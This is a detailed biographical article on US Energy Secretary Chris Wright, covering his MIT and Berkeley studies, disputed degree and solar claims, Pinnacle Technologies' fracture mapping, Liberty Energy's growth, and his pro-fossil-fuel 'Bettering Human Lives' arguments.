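# Chris Wright: career from MIT and Liberty Energy to US Energy Secretary

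## What office does Chris Wright hold, and what did he study?

Chris Wright (born 1965) is an American engineer and businessman who has served as US Secretary of Energy since February 2025. He heads the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories, maintains the nuclear arsenal and approves natural gas exports. He came from the oil and gas business, where he had founded several companies. ABC News' *What to know about Chris Wright* noted that he had no government experience when President Trump chose him. He was still in office in autumn 2026. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) records an interview with him as secretary that aired on September 6, and Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026) records another from New York Climate Week later that month.

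The main dates of his career are as follows.

| Years | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 1985–1988 | Graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, and at MIT |
| 1992–2006 | Founder and chief executive of Pinnacle Technologies, which measured where underground fractures had grown |
| Until 2006 | Chairman of Stroud Energy, an early shale gas producer |
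| 2011–2025 | Founder and chief executive of Liberty Energy, at first called Liberty Oilfield Services |
| 2024 | Board member of the nuclear company Oklo; nomination as Energy Secretary on November 16 |
| 2025 | Senate confirmation on February 3; start in office on February 4 |

### What the Energy Secretary controls

Much of the job concerns nuclear weapons and scientific research rather than oil, gas or power plants. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the committee that examined Wright's nomination, pointed out that roughly half of the department's budget goes to nuclear weapons and to cleaning up waste from Cold War weapons production. The National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within DOE, designs and maintains the warheads through contractors. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Wright Nomination* (2025),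 Wright named the state of the arsenal and the stability of the electricity grid as his biggest concerns in the job. The department is also the country's largest funder of basic research in the physical sciences. Its laboratories include Los Alamos and Sandia, both in New Mexico.

The energy secretary has a few strong powers over energy policy and many weak ones. The Interior Department, for instance, leases federal land for drilling, but companies need permission from the Department of Energy (DOE) to export liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. When Trump nominated Wright, the Biden administration had paused new export approvals for about a year. On December 1, 2026, DOE authorized a 15.45% increase in exports from a Texas plant owned by Cheniere Energy, according to the department's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from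 Corpus Christi LNG* (2026). The secretary also oversees an office that lends to energy projects and can order power plants to keep running in an emergency. Wright has used the emergency power to keep several coal plants open, although regional grid operators had agreed to let them close. In September 2026, a court ruled against his use of that power where no emergency existed.

These powers also give the secretary a large part in federal AI policy. The laboratories house some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the DOE leads the Genesis Mission, a federal program Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research at the laboratories. Wright gave AI more prominence once he was in office. In the prepared text of his opening statement to the Senate in January 2025, Wright (2025) listed the department's missions as energy, innovation, weapons and nuclear waste. Senators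 then asked him in writing how he would build on an earlier DOE proposal for AI at the laboratories, and he replied that he looked forward to learning more about it, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Questions for the Record Submitted to Mr. Christopher A. Wright* (2025). Five months after his opening statement, Wright (2025), in *Testimony of Secretary Christopher Wright*, repeated the list of missions almost word for word and added AI. He has since compared the development of AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb and created Los Alamos. AI policy also involves electricity, because data centers could take about one-seventh of US demand in 2040, roughly three times what they use now, according to a Rhodium Group projection cited in E&E News' *Fact-checking Chris Wright on energy*. In October 2025 Wright directed the Federal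 Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power lines, to consider letting large users and the power plants beside them apply jointly for a grid connection.

### Fracking, and the companies that do it

Wright made his career in hydraulic fracturing (fracking), the pumping of fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the rock so that oil or gas can flow out. Gas in a conventional field sits in porous rock and often flows up a well by itself. Shale is so tight that gas wells drilled into it are rarely profitable without fracking.

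A drilling crew bores down to the shale, often a mile or two below the surface, then steers the drill sideways along the layer. The crew lines the hole with steel and cement, and small explosive charges punch holes through the lining. Pumps at the surface then force in water, mixed with sand and a small share of chemicals, until the pressure cracks the rock outward from the well. When the pumps stop, the sand keeps the weight of the rock above from squeezing the cracks shut, and gas seeps between the grains into the well. Engineers call such grains, whether sand or ceramic, proppant, because they prop the cracks open. The crew repeats the process many times along the horizontal stretch.

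The same method works for oil. Senator John Hoeven said at Wright's hearing that North Dakota produced less than 100,000 barrels a day when he became its governor in 2001, and later reached 1.5 million. He credited the increase partly to state policy and partly to entrepreneurs such as Wright.

Wright has run both an oil and gas producer and an oilfield services company, under very similar names. A producer holds the rights to the oil and gas, decides where to drill, and earns money by selling what it extracts. A services company does work such as fracturing for a fee, on wells that other companies own. It gets paid regardless of how much a well produces, but its orders fall when producers stop drilling. Wright (2024), in *Written Statement of Chris Wright*, described Liberty Energy to a House committee as an oilfield services firm that fractures shale wells for producers. Liberty Resources,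 which he founded in 2010, was a producer. An older biography of Wright at the University of Colorado Boulder lists it separately and places its wells in the Bakken, the shale formation under North Dakota that accounts for most of the growth Hoeven described.

### Degrees and graduate study

MIT awarded Wright a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in 1985. In his opening statement to the Senate, he said he had enrolled there "specifically to work on fusion energy", the energy released when light atomic nuclei join, as happens in the sun. The statement gives fusion only as his reason for enrolling, but some reports of the hearing went further. Zhang (2025), in *Energy Secretary Nominee Calls for ‘Energy Abundance’ Through Innovation*, wrote that he had worked on fusion as a student, and the trade publication Utility Dive wrote that he had studied it.

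The Lever, an investigative news outlet, gives the most detailed account of Wright's student years. It examined his school records for a June 2025 article, Isenberg's *Is Trump’s Energy Czar Lying About Work Experience in Solar?*, which reports that Wright wrote his undergraduate thesis on whether semi-viscous materials could damp vibrations in spacecraft. Vibrations die away slowly in orbit because there is no air to resist them, and a layer of soft material can help by turning the motion into heat. This mechanical engineering problem has no obvious connection to fusion, although the thesis topic does not rule out other laboratory work.

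After graduating, Wright spent one semester at Berkeley. The university confirmed to The Lever that it had employed him as a teaching assistant in its department of electrical engineering and computer science. He returned to MIT as a graduate student in February 1986 and withdrew in January 1988.

MIT News' *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright ’85 visits MIT*, an account of his return to the campus in September 2025, says he spent two and a half years as a graduate student in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, while The Lever's dates allow a little under two. MIT may have included his autumn semester at Berkeley, which would bring the total close to two and a half years. Both accounts say he left before finishing, and MIT's adds that he left to go into business. During the visit, his hosts took him to the basement laboratory where he had done his research, which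 is now a facility for work on electrical machines.

Some biographies nevertheless say that Wright has a master's degree. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado also said so when he introduced Wright at the hearing, stating that he had studied nuclear energy in detail at MIT and "got a master's". Wright spoke soon afterwards and thanked Hickenlooper for his kind remarks, but did not correct him. In his own statement, Wright said only that he had "started graduate school" at Berkeley.

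Wright did graduate work at Berkeley and MIT, but the evidence strongly suggests that he earned a graduate degree from neither. The Department of Energy's official biography, *Chris Wright*, separates the undergraduate degree that he "completed" from his "graduate work" at the two universities. The University of Colorado biography used nearly the same words during his years at Liberty, so the careful phrasing predates his political career. The news office at MIT, which would have awarded the master's degree, says that he left to become an entrepreneur. The same MIT article lists degrees after alumni's names, with "SM" for a master's. It lists one energy executive on Wright's panel as "’01, SM ’02", but Wright only as "’85". Hickenlooper's remark is much weaker evidence than any of these, because it came from a senator's friendly introduction and was not made under oath.

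### The claim to have worked in solar energy

Wright's statements about solar energy are harder to check, partly because they vary. In his opening statement he said that at Berkeley he had "worked on solar energy as well as power electronics", the circuits that convert and control electric power. Later in the hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada complained that he had left solar out of a list of energy sources. He had mentioned it, but he apologized for any oversight and told her, "I worked in solar energy." He told Hickenlooper that he had spent most of his career on changing the energy system, in nuclear, solar, geothermal and now battery storage.

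Others have described Wright's solar work, which may have been only a semester of student research, as part of his career. Hickenlooper told the committee that Wright's "first years working were in solar". Trump's nomination announcement, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Chris Wright (secretary of energy)*, listed solar among the fields in which he had worked, and the DOE biography describes a career that included solar as well as oil and gas.

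The Lever searched his school records and corporate disclosures for evidence of any of this, and consulted people who had followed his career and companies closely. It reported finding no evidence that Wright "ever studied, invested in, or worked in solar energy". It also made a more serious allegation, that a résumé he had submitted to Congress contained what "appears to be false information" about his solar experience. No court or congressional committee is known to have ruled on that allegation.

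A DOE spokesperson replied that Wright had "worked with and advised on a variety of different energy sources" over a career of several decades. This broad description includes no specific solar employer or project.

The Lever's finding is stronger evidence against some claims than others. A student project from the autumn of 1985 could easily leave no trace in a university's files. Such a project would also fit with power electronics, since solar panels produce direct current that must be converted before it can feed the grid. Berkeley's confirmation that Wright was a teaching assistant neither supports the project nor rules it out. The claim about Berkeley is therefore unproven but may well be true, in which case it amounts to one semester.

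No record has turned up of Wright having a job or a business in solar, though either would normally leave some trace, such as an employer, an investment or colleagues who remember. The only employer that biographies give for the years between MIT and Pinnacle is Hunter Geophysics, a fracturing company, which leaves little room for the first years in solar that Hickenlooper described. Wright told the Senate that Liberty worked directly in geothermal energy and had partnerships in nuclear power and batteries, which accounts for three of the four fields he named to Hickenlooper. He did not mention solar, the fourth, when he described the company's business.

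## What did Pinnacle Technologies contribute to shale gas?

Wright entered the oil and gas business in the late 1980s, when he took a job at Hunter Geophysics. He recalled in a profile by Hart Energy, a trade publisher, that Hunter had a technology whose main use was in oil and gas, and that looking at the industry's figures led him to question whether both were running out. The profile also mentions a job in geothermal energy after graduate school, which may have been the one at Hunter, but doesn't name the employer.

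In 1992 Wright founded Pinnacle Technologies with Bruce Braden, Hunter's chief financial officer. Pinnacle sold measurements, software and advice to the companies that extracted shale gas, though some biographies wrongly call it an extraction firm. Its best-known service was fracture mapping, which measures where an underground fracture has grown and in which direction. Producers were paying for large treatments whose results they could not see. *Development of an Advanced Hydraulic Fracture Mapping System*, a report for DOE by Warpinski, Wolhart and colleagues at Pinnacle, explains that engineers had mostly inferred a fracture's shape from pressure readings and the well's later output.

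Pinnacle also sold FracProPT, a fracture simulator. An engineer enters the properties of the rock, the fluid and the pumping schedule, and the program calculates how long, tall and wide the fracture should become. Some accounts of Wright's career mistakenly describe FracPro as tiltmeter software. Tiltmeters measure the fracture that actually forms, and engineers can use those measurements to correct the simulator. In a press release about its purchase of Pinnacle, CARBO Ceramics (2002), a maker of ceramic proppant, called FracProPT the most widely used fracture simulation model in the world. Wright told the Denver Business Journal in 2019 that he had led the team that created FracPro, but the press release does not name the program's creators, so his role in creating it rests on his own account.

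### How fracture mapping works

A fracture deep underground may open by less than an inch, but it pushes aside the rock on either side, and that movement spreads through the surrounding rock to the surface. Above a vertical fracture, the ground sinks very slightly in a trough along the crack and rises on both sides.

Nobody could see or feel the change, but a tiltmeter can record it. The instrument works like a carpenter's level. A gas bubble sits in a glass case of conductive liquid, and electrodes detect the bubble's movement when the case tips. According to Warpinski, Wolhart and colleagues, the tiltmeters used in mapping can register one nanoradian, the slope of a line that rises one millimeter over a thousand kilometers. A crew sets out a ring of tiltmeters around the well before pumping starts. Afterwards, an analyst calculates the tilt that a fracture of a given direction and steepness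 would cause at each instrument, then adjusts the modeled fracture until the calculated tilts match the readings as closely as possible.

Surface tiltmeters are good at finding a fracture's direction and its angle from the vertical. If the fluid has opened cracks in several planes, they also show how much fluid went into each. They are poor at measuring length because they are so far from the fracture. To measure length and height, a crew lowers a tougher tiltmeter into a neighboring well, close to the depth of the fracture.

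Microseismic monitoring detects the very small earthquakes that fracturing sets off in nearby rock. Receivers in a neighboring well pick up a fast compression wave and a slower shear wave from each one. The delay between them gives the distance to the source, and the way the rock shakes gives its direction. Plotted together, the sources form a cloud around the fracture that shows its overall shape.

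Each method covers some of the other's weaknesses. Noise from drilling or pumping can drown out the tiny earthquakes, and some rock layers produce hardly any. Tiltmeters still respond to the fracture in these cases, but they lose detail with distance and blend several fractures into one average, while microseismic monitoring can show a complicated network. Most sites have at most one suitable well close enough for downhole instruments, so producers had to choose one method. The DOE project described by Warpinski, Wolhart and colleagues ran from 2004 to early 2007 and built a prototype that put both types of instrument in a single well.

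Tiltmeter results also depend on the analyst's model of the fracture. Sandia National Laboratories checked this at Mounds, Oklahoma, where engineers were injecting drilling waste underground and had taken core samples from the fractured zones. Warpinski and Engler compared the tiltmeter results with microseismic data and other measurements in *Assessment of Downhole-Tiltmeter Fracture Monitoring at the Mounds Drill Cuttings Injection Test* (2001). Their model did not fully fit the tilt readings, so they tested possible explanations, such as layers in the rock and a second fracture.

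### The refracturing test in the Barnett Shale

The most detailed account of Pinnacle's early work in shale is Siebrits, Elbel and colleagues' *Refracture Reorientation Enhances Gas Production in Barnett Shale Tight Gas Wells*, which was presented at a conference in October 2000 and reprinted by a Texas petroleum course in 2001. Wright was one of its ten authors and one of four from Pinnacle. Mitchell Energy had been drilling in the Barnett Shale of north Texas since 1981. Engineers from Pinnacle, Mitchell and the oilfield services company Schlumberger wanted to know whether fracturing an old well there a second time could open a crack in a new direction and reach untouched gas.

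In theory, a vertical fracture opens against the weakest horizontal stress, so it runs at right angles to that stress. As the well produces gas, pressure falls in an oval zone around the fracture, and the stress parallel to the fracture drops faster than the stress across it. If the parallel stress becomes the weaker of the two, a second fracture should start at right angles to the first. It should keep that direction until slightly beyond the depleted zone, where the original stresses turn it. Wright and various co-authors had reported in 1994 and 1995 that second fractures changed direction in soft, shallow rock, including at the Lost Hills field in California. The Barnett is much harder to map because it lies about 7,000 feet down.

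Mitchell had already refractured several Barnett wells successfully. The team simulated one of them, Well C, and could not reproduce its output with a longer fracture in the original plane, but a slightly shorter one at right angles to the original matched it closely. Siebrits and colleagues found this convincing but acknowledged that other solutions were possible. Mitchell then chose Well A for a field test.

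Crews pumped about 17,000 barrels of water and a little sand into Well A over five and a half hours, while 24 tiltmeters measured the tilt of the ground surface. The original fracture ran N40°E, or 40 degrees east of north. The new one started at N5°W and curved gradually to N66°W, 106 degrees from the original. Gas output rose from between 50,000 and 100,000 cubic feet a day to 750,000, then fell to about 300,000 after six months. By then, the extra gas had paid for the treatment.

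This partly supported the theory. The new fracture had turned a long way, but it began only 45 degrees from the original instead of the predicted 90. Natural cracks in the rock could also explain its direction, since a study about three miles away had found them running N65°W, almost exactly the new fracture's final direction. The tiltmeters gave some evidence against this. If the new fracture had broken into a natural crack and followed it, the signal should have changed abruptly, as it had in a survey at Lost Hills, but at Well A it changed gradually.

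The test also produced data on Well B, because the same tiltmeters were in place when Mitchell refractured it for a separate study. A first small injection opened a crack 93 degrees from the original direction, close to the prediction, but a second was only 40 degrees away and the main fracture 25. Siebrits and colleagues judged that turn too small to confirm the theory, although the well's output rose substantially.

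The gain at Well B makes it harder to attribute the gain at Well A to the fracture's change in direction. Crews had also made new holes in the lining of both wells and used a different fluid than before, and either change could have helped. The test showed that refracturing could pay and that surface tiltmeters could track a turning fracture 7,000 feet down. But with only two wells and no comparison well, there was no way to tell how much of the extra gas came from the change in direction.

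### The mapping project of 2001

A larger project in the summer of 2001 combined surface tiltmeters, downhole tiltmeters and microseismic monitoring in the Barnett. Wright, then Pinnacle's president, discussed such combined mapping at a Society of Petroleum Engineers conference the following year. According to Moritis (2002), in *SPE*, he explained that the Barnett benefits from treatments that open long, wide zones of connected cracks. In such tight rock, a well's output depends heavily on how much rock surface the cracks expose.

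The project team used the results to build a simulator that matched the fractures they had measured, and to identify more wells to refracture and places to drill new ones between existing wells. Engineers had often pictured a Barnett fracture as one long vertical crack draining an oval area of rock. If that picture was wrong, a producer could waste money drilling into rock that a neighboring well had already drained, or leave good rock untouched.

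### Did Pinnacle create the fracture mapping industry?

The Department of Energy biography credits Pinnacle with creating the hydraulic fracture mapping industry and helping to launch commercial shale gas production in the late 1990s. Both claims also appear in the older University of Colorado Boulder biography, which credits Pinnacle with creating the industry by "developing and commercializing tiltmeter and microseismic fracture mapping".

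The claim is strongest for tiltmeters. In 1998, Wright and his colleagues published a series of papers on surface and downhole tiltmeter mapping, and described the downhole version as a new tool. By 2002, Wright said, surface tilt mapping was used on more than 1,000 treatments a year. When CARBO bought Pinnacle, it called the company the world's leading provider of fracture diagnostic services. Halliburton, which later bought most of Pinnacle, described it in similar words. Both buyers had reason to praise their purchase, but two large companies in the same business are unlikely to have been badly wrong about who led it.

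Microseismic mapping had other important contributors. At the 2002 conference, S.C. Maxwell of Engineering Seismology Group, a Canadian firm, reported on microseismic monitoring of several Barnett treatments between March 2000 and December 2001. That work began more than a year before the summer 2001 project. According to a Hart Energy article, a two-year microseismic project in the Barnett, apparently the same one, produced the first field evidence that treatments there were creating complex fracture patterns. The producer, Devon Energy, which bought Mitchell in January 2002, changed the spacing of its new wells as a result.

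Public money also helped to develop the technology. The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), part of DOE, says that the department funded various microseismic projects and that the microseismic business grew to an estimated $50 million a year. Some of the federal support went to Pinnacle, for the combined instrument and for *Stimulation Technologies for Deep Well Completions*, a study of fracturing in deep gas wells. Both projects came after Pinnacle was well established, so they do not explain its early success. Pinnacle also gained expertise from a national laboratory through Norman Warpinski, who assessed the Mounds test for Sandia and was later the lead author of Pinnacle's report on the combined instrument.

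On this evidence, Pinnacle probably did more than any other company to make tiltmeter mapping a routine commercial service. Saying that it "created" fracture mapping as a whole is too strong, because microseismic mapping also owed a good deal to government research and to competitors.

### Did it help launch shale gas in the late 1990s?

The second claim is weaker, largely because of the dates. Dan Steward, who wrote a book on the Barnett's history, described in Hart Energy how Mitchell made the shale profitable. Mitchell began developing its first promising area in the late 1980s with very large treatments that used thick gel. In 1997, after gas prices fell, it started testing a cheaper mixture of water and a little sand. By October 1998 it had found that the new treatments cut fracturing costs by about half, and that most wells started at similar rates and later settled at higher ones.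 Steward credits this change with the rapid expansion of drilling that followed.

No dated record has emerged of Pinnacle working for Mitchell before 1998. The refracturing test at Well A used the water-and-sand method, which Siebrits and colleagues called Mitchell's "current fracturing procedure", so the test cannot have taken place before 1997. It probably came after Mitchell had settled on the method, in which case it could not have prompted the change. The paper also cites a 1992 study of fracture directions at a Mitchell well, but another firm, CER Corporation, carried it out for the Gas Research Institute, the industry's research body.

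There are two hints that Pinnacle was involved earlier. Wright told Hart Energy that he met someone from Mitchell who persuaded him to try his technology in the Barnett, but the profile gives no date. Siebrits and colleagues also mention that tiltmeter and microseismic data had confirmed the direction of the original fractures, but they don't say who collected the data or when. Pinnacle could have done some of that work in 1997 or 1998. But there is no sign that its measurements led Mitchell to try the new fluid, and Steward attributes the trials to the fall in gas prices.

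Mapping did contribute to the Barnett's later expansion. Mitchell's engineers came to believe that disappointing wells in the gas-bearing area resulted from poor fracturing rather than poor rock, which gave them a reason to keep trying outside the original area. Steward writes that microseismic mapping provided "some of the support for this conclusion", alongside Mitchell's own early horizontal wells, but he does not name the firm that did the mapping. Pinnacle can fairly be credited with helping producers understand and expand the Barnett from about 2000 onward, but Mitchell deserves most of the credit for the breakthrough of 1997 and 1998.

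### The sales to CARBO and Halliburton

CARBO Ceramics completed its purchase of Pinnacle on May 31, 2002, for 324,226 of its own shares and about $12.4 million in cash, according to its *Form 8-K* (2002). CARBO Ceramics' *Form 10-Q* (2002) gives the full cost as $26.8 million, which also included $11.2 million for the shares, $2.6 million for stock options for Pinnacle's employees, and $0.6 million in direct costs. These filings contradict a common account of Wright's career, which says he sold Pinnacle to Halliburton in 2006.

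Pinnacle was still a small company, with revenue of $9.4 million in 2001. CARBO hoped Pinnacle would help it sell proppant. In the announcement attached to CARBO Ceramics' *Form 8-K* of May 22, 2002, chief executive Mark Pearson argued that producers who understood fracturing better would be more willing to pay for high-quality ceramic proppant. Wright stayed on as Pinnacle's president and became a vice president of CARBO. He ran Pinnacle, now a subsidiary of a public company, until 2006.

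CARBO Ceramics sold Pinnacle to Halliburton on October 10, 2008, for $143.7 million in cash, according to its *Form 8-K* (2008). The sale could not have happened in 2006, because CARBO still owned Pinnacle when it filed an annual report in 2008. The price consisted of $137.0 million for the business and a preliminary $6.7 million adjustment for working capital, according to CARBO's *Unaudited Pro Forma Consolidated Financial Statements*. Halliburton received the mapping and monitoring business and the Pinnacle name. CARBO said it kept FracProPT, the fracture design and consulting business, and Applied Geomechanics, which made tiltmeters for other kinds of ground measurement.

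By then Wright had been gone for about two years. The mistaken date may come from his departure in 2006, or from the sale that year of Stroud Energy, another company he chaired.

### Stroud Energy

Wright was chairman of Stroud from 2000 to 2006, according to radio station KOA's biography of him, *Chris Wright, CEO and Chairman of the Board of Liberty Oilfield Services* (2023). Unlike Pinnacle, Stroud was a producer, and it operated mainly in Texas. Its revenue rose from $42.3 million in 2004 to $55.6 million in 2005, according to its audited accounts in Range Resources' *Form 8-K/A* (2006). In September 2005, Stroud reorganized and raised $91.2 million after costs by selling 6.25 million new shares privately.

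Range Resources, another gas producer, agreed to buy Stroud in May 2006. Oil & Gas Journal's *Range Resources to acquire Stroud Energy* (2006) reported a price of $450 million, including $82 million of debt. Accounts of Wright's career usually cite the $450 million figure. When the deal closed on June 19, Range put the total at about $440 million: $168.7 million in cash, $107.2 million of assumed debt, and the rest in Range shares. Wright can have received only part of the proceeds, because investors in the 2005 offering had bought nearly two-fifths of the company.

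Shale gas was only part of Stroud's business, though the University of Colorado biography calls the company "an early shale gas producer". When Range agreed to buy it, Stroud had interests in 126 producing wells and held leases in the Barnett Shale, the Cotton Valley (mostly sandstone) and the Austin Chalk (a limestone).

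## How did Wright build Liberty, and what did he argue as its chief executive?

Wright next founded Liberty Resources, an oil producer, in September 2010 to drill in the Bakken shale. Two former executives of CARBO Ceramics, the company that had bought Pinnacle, helped him run it. They lined up about $50 million from people who had invested with them before, then decided the opportunity was bigger than they had thought and brought in Riverstone Holdings, a private investment firm.

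The new company had trouble getting its wells fractured. In Oil & Gas Financial Journal's interview *Fracturing and completion expertise boosts Liberty Resources in Bakken* (2011), Wright recalled that 15 years earlier a typical well had cost $1 million to drill and $150,000 to fracture. In the Bakken he was paying $4 million for drilling and $4 million to $5 million for fracturing and related work. Demand had grown so fast that crews were scarce and expensive, and their work was of fairly low quality. In March 2011 he and his partners formed their own fracturing company, Liberty Oilfield Services, which started work in North Dakota around the end of that year.

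Liberty Resources sold most of its assets to another producer, Kodiak Oil & Gas, in July 2013 for about $680 million, according to Hart Energy's *Liberty Resources II Returns To Williston Basin With $455 Million Acquisition*. Riverstone then committed $350 million to a successor, which Wright also led. *What the Future of Oil Drilling Will Look Like* (Gold, 2015) described a 15-square-mile Liberty Resources site on the North Dakota prairie, where Wright said he wanted to build "the world's greatest oil factory".

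Liberty Oilfield Services took on outside customers and became much the larger business. It changed its name to Liberty Energy in 2022.

### Growth through two slumps

Fracturing companies measure their size in fleets. A fleet is the set of pumps, blenders and other machines, mostly on trailers, that a crew needs for one job. Liberty had one fleet in December 2011, six in mid-2016 and 19 in December 2017, according to Liberty Oilfield Services' *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2018), a draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares.

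Much of this growth began in a slump. Oil prices fell sharply in late 2014, and over the next two years the country's usable fracturing capacity shrank by 40% to 60%. Liberty reported keeping more than 95% of its equipment in use, though this was easier with six fleets than it would have been for a much larger company, and it still had to accept much lower prices. It cut executives' salaries and furloughed some employees but laid nobody off, while its main competitors cut roughly 30% to 50% of their staff. In 2016 it more than doubled its capacity by buying nine used fleets, some from a rival called Sanjel. It lost $4.4 million in the last quarter of that year, but it had crews and machines ready when drilling recovered, and it estimated a profit of at least $54 million for the same quarter of 2017.

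Liberty joined the New York Stock Exchange in January 2018. It had planned to offer 10.7 million shares at $14 to $16 each, but sold 14.6 million at $17, for a total of about $249 million (Liberty Oilfield Services, 2018). Revenue reached $2.16 billion that year. In the company's *Annual Report 2018*, Wright told shareholders that Liberty had become one of the top four US onshore fracturing companies, by wells completed, "entirely through organic growth". That claim is hard to reconcile with the purchases of 2016, which supplied nine of the 22 fleets Liberty had planned to have running by mid-2018.

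The company competed partly on data. By 2018 it had a database of more than 60,000 shale wells, covering each well's rock, fracturing treatment and output. Its engineers used statistics to separate the effect of one choice, such as pumping more sand, from the effect of better rock. They then factored in costs to find the design that would produce oil most cheaply per barrel. They could demonstrate new techniques for Liberty Resources, a friendly customer. Liberty also developed quieter pumps, which made it easier for producers to work near houses, and moved sand in closed containers to reduce dust.

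Wright credited much of Liberty's success to its treatment of employees, and the company reported much lower staff turnover than its competitors. But in 2024 it settled a case in which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused it of tolerating racial slurs at a Texas oil field.

The pandemic brought a deeper slump. Liberty's revenue fell 81% from a year earlier to $88 million in the second quarter of 2020, according to JPT's *Schlumberger Dumps Fracturing Operations, Making Liberty Oilfield Services a Force* (2020). Wright idled equipment rather than take jobs at a loss. Liberty could wait because it had always avoided borrowing.

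Liberty could also afford a large acquisition. On August 31, 2020, Schlumberger, one of the world's largest oilfield services companies, announced that it would transfer OneStim, its onshore fracturing business in the United States and Canada, to Liberty (Schlumberger, 2020). Liberty paid entirely in new shares, which it valued at $448 million. The deal gave Schlumberger 37% of the enlarged company and two seats on its board. JPT noted that Schlumberger had paid almost as much, $430 million, for a single competitor's pumping business in 2018. The deal doubled Liberty's working capacity and added as much again in idle equipment, which Liberty could refit or strip for parts. The two businesses had combined revenue of $5.2 billion in 2019, enough to rank second in the industry. The companies completed the deal on December 31, 2020 (Schlumberger, 2021).

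Stock market returns suggest that Liberty handled the slump better than most of its peers. An investor who put $100 into Liberty at the end of 2019 had $94 a year later, while the same sum in an index of oil service companies had shrunk to $58. By the end of 2024, the Liberty shares were worth $188 and the index investment $102, according to Liberty Energy's *Form 10-K* (2025). The same sum in the S&P 500 had grown to $197, slightly more than in Liberty.

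### Siren Energy and Wright's last full year

In April 2023 Liberty bought Siren Energy, which compresses natural gas in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico and trucks it to places without a pipeline. Press reports gave the price as $78 million. Liberty recorded $75.7 million, after later adjustments and subtracting the cash that came with the business. Fracturing pumps traditionally burn diesel, and Liberty was replacing its diesel pumps with ones that run on gas, which is usually cheaper, or on electricity from gas generators. The purchase gave Liberty a fuel supply for the new pumps.

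In 2024, Wright's last full year in charge, Liberty had about 40 fleets, 5,700 employees and revenue of $4.3 billion. Revenue fell 9% from 2023 because Liberty's prices dropped, although it did more work. Net income fell from $556 million to $316 million, and $49 million of the company's 2024 pre-tax profit was a paper gain on shares it held in other companies.

Liberty's exact rank that year is uncertain because the claim to second place rests on combined revenue from 2019. In his April 2024 statement to a House committee, Wright said that Liberty fractured roughly 20% of the onshore wells drilled in the United States and Canada. Morningstar's *Liberty Energy Inc* calls it "one of the largest pressure pumpers in North America", which is the safest description.

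### The three editions of *Bettering Human Lives*

Wright set out his views on energy most fully in a company report called *Bettering Human Lives*. Some accounts date it to 2021 and others to 2024 because Liberty published three editions.

The first edition appeared in June 2021 as *2020 ESG Report: Bettering Human Lives*, according to a footnote in Gusek (2024), House testimony by Ron Gusek, then Liberty's president. Companies normally use an ESG (environmental, social and governance) report to tell investors about things like their own emissions and labor practices. Wright instead used more than 40 pages to explain what his industry had done for humanity, as Hart Energy reported approvingly. Liberty Energy (2022) issued the second edition in August 2022, with new material on food and geopolitics. The third is dated January 2024, and Liberty Energy (2024) announced it on February 5. This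 third edition is the 180-page report that critics usually quote, so accounts that date that report to 2021 have probably confused it with the first.

### The case for oil and gas

Wright argues that people need energy to grow and cook food, pump clean water, run hospitals and light schools, and that by his count about a third of humanity still lacks modern energy. When the first US oil well began operating in 1859, roughly 90% of the world lived in extreme poverty. The share is now below 10%, and life expectancy has doubled. Wright concludes that the world should aim to end energy poverty, the lack of access to electricity or modern fuels, by 2050. Liberty Energy's *Bettering Human Lives* (2024) ranks that goal above reaching net-zero carbon emissions by the same date.

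Wright then argued that oil, gas and coal are very hard to replace because electricity is only part of what they provide. In his House statement, he pointed out that manufacturers make nitrogen fertilizer mainly from natural gas, and that without this fertilizer existing farmland could feed only about half the world's population. Nearly all plastics come from fossil fuels. He also said that steelmakers have no commercially viable way to do without fossil fuels. This applies mainly to new steel made from ore, since electric furnaces already melt scrap on a large scale. He added that the world's use of energy from oil, gas and coal had grown by 60% since governments drafted the Kyoto climate agreement in the 1990s.

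Wright acknowledged climate change. The report accepts that human activity contributes significantly to warming of about 1.3°C over the past 150 years, and that seas will probably rise another 15 inches this century, according to American Oil & Gas Reporter's *Hydrocarbon Development Equals Improved Lives*. But it calls climate change "far from the world's greatest threat to human life". On this view, a policy that makes energy more expensive harms poor people now to reduce a smaller harm later. Wright also credited gas with well over half of the steep fall in US greenhouse gas emissions over the previous 15 years, because it had replaced coal in power plants.

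Wright's argument is strongest on cooking. Smoke from wood fires is a major cause of early death in poor countries, and a family that switches to bottled gas gets cleaner air immediately. The wider historical argument is less certain because energy, medicine, sanitation and trade all improved together. Liberty's annual report for 2018 credited the fall in poverty to liberty and modern medicine as well as affordable energy. Kenya's need for more energy also does not show that rich countries should burn more oil and gas.

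Wright's conclusion is also in tension with his premise. By ProPublica's summary, he believes people without modern energy should get the cheapest source available to them. In some places that will be bottled gas, but in others it may be a solar panel, and solar costs have fallen quickly. ProPublica found that the 2024 report suggests little role for anything other than hydrocarbons. This is a slight overstatement, because the report also says nuclear power "could be more impactful" than wind and solar.

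### The foundation and the campaigns

Wright put part of the argument into practice through the Bettering Human Lives Foundation, a charity that promotes cleaner cooking in Africa. He set it up in 2023 by some accounts and in 2024 according to ProPublica. Colorado records show it began with $11,450 and spent all of it on administration, but those figures probably predate its main funding. Liberty gave the foundation $0.9 million in 2024 and reported that it supported two companies, in Kenya and Ghana, that were converting schools from firewood to liquefied petroleum gas (bottled propane or butane). Some biographies confuse this fuel with liquefied natural gas, which households do not cook with directly.

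His publicity campaigns were more combative. In 2019 he filmed himself and other employees drinking fracking fluid to show that it was harmless. The video could show only that one mixture was safe to swallow in a small amount. Companies vary the chemicals from job to job, and the environmental concerns also include spills, leaking wells and the dirty water that returns to the surface. Liberty itself warned investors of a 2016 Environmental Protection Agency finding that fracking-related activities may affect drinking water.

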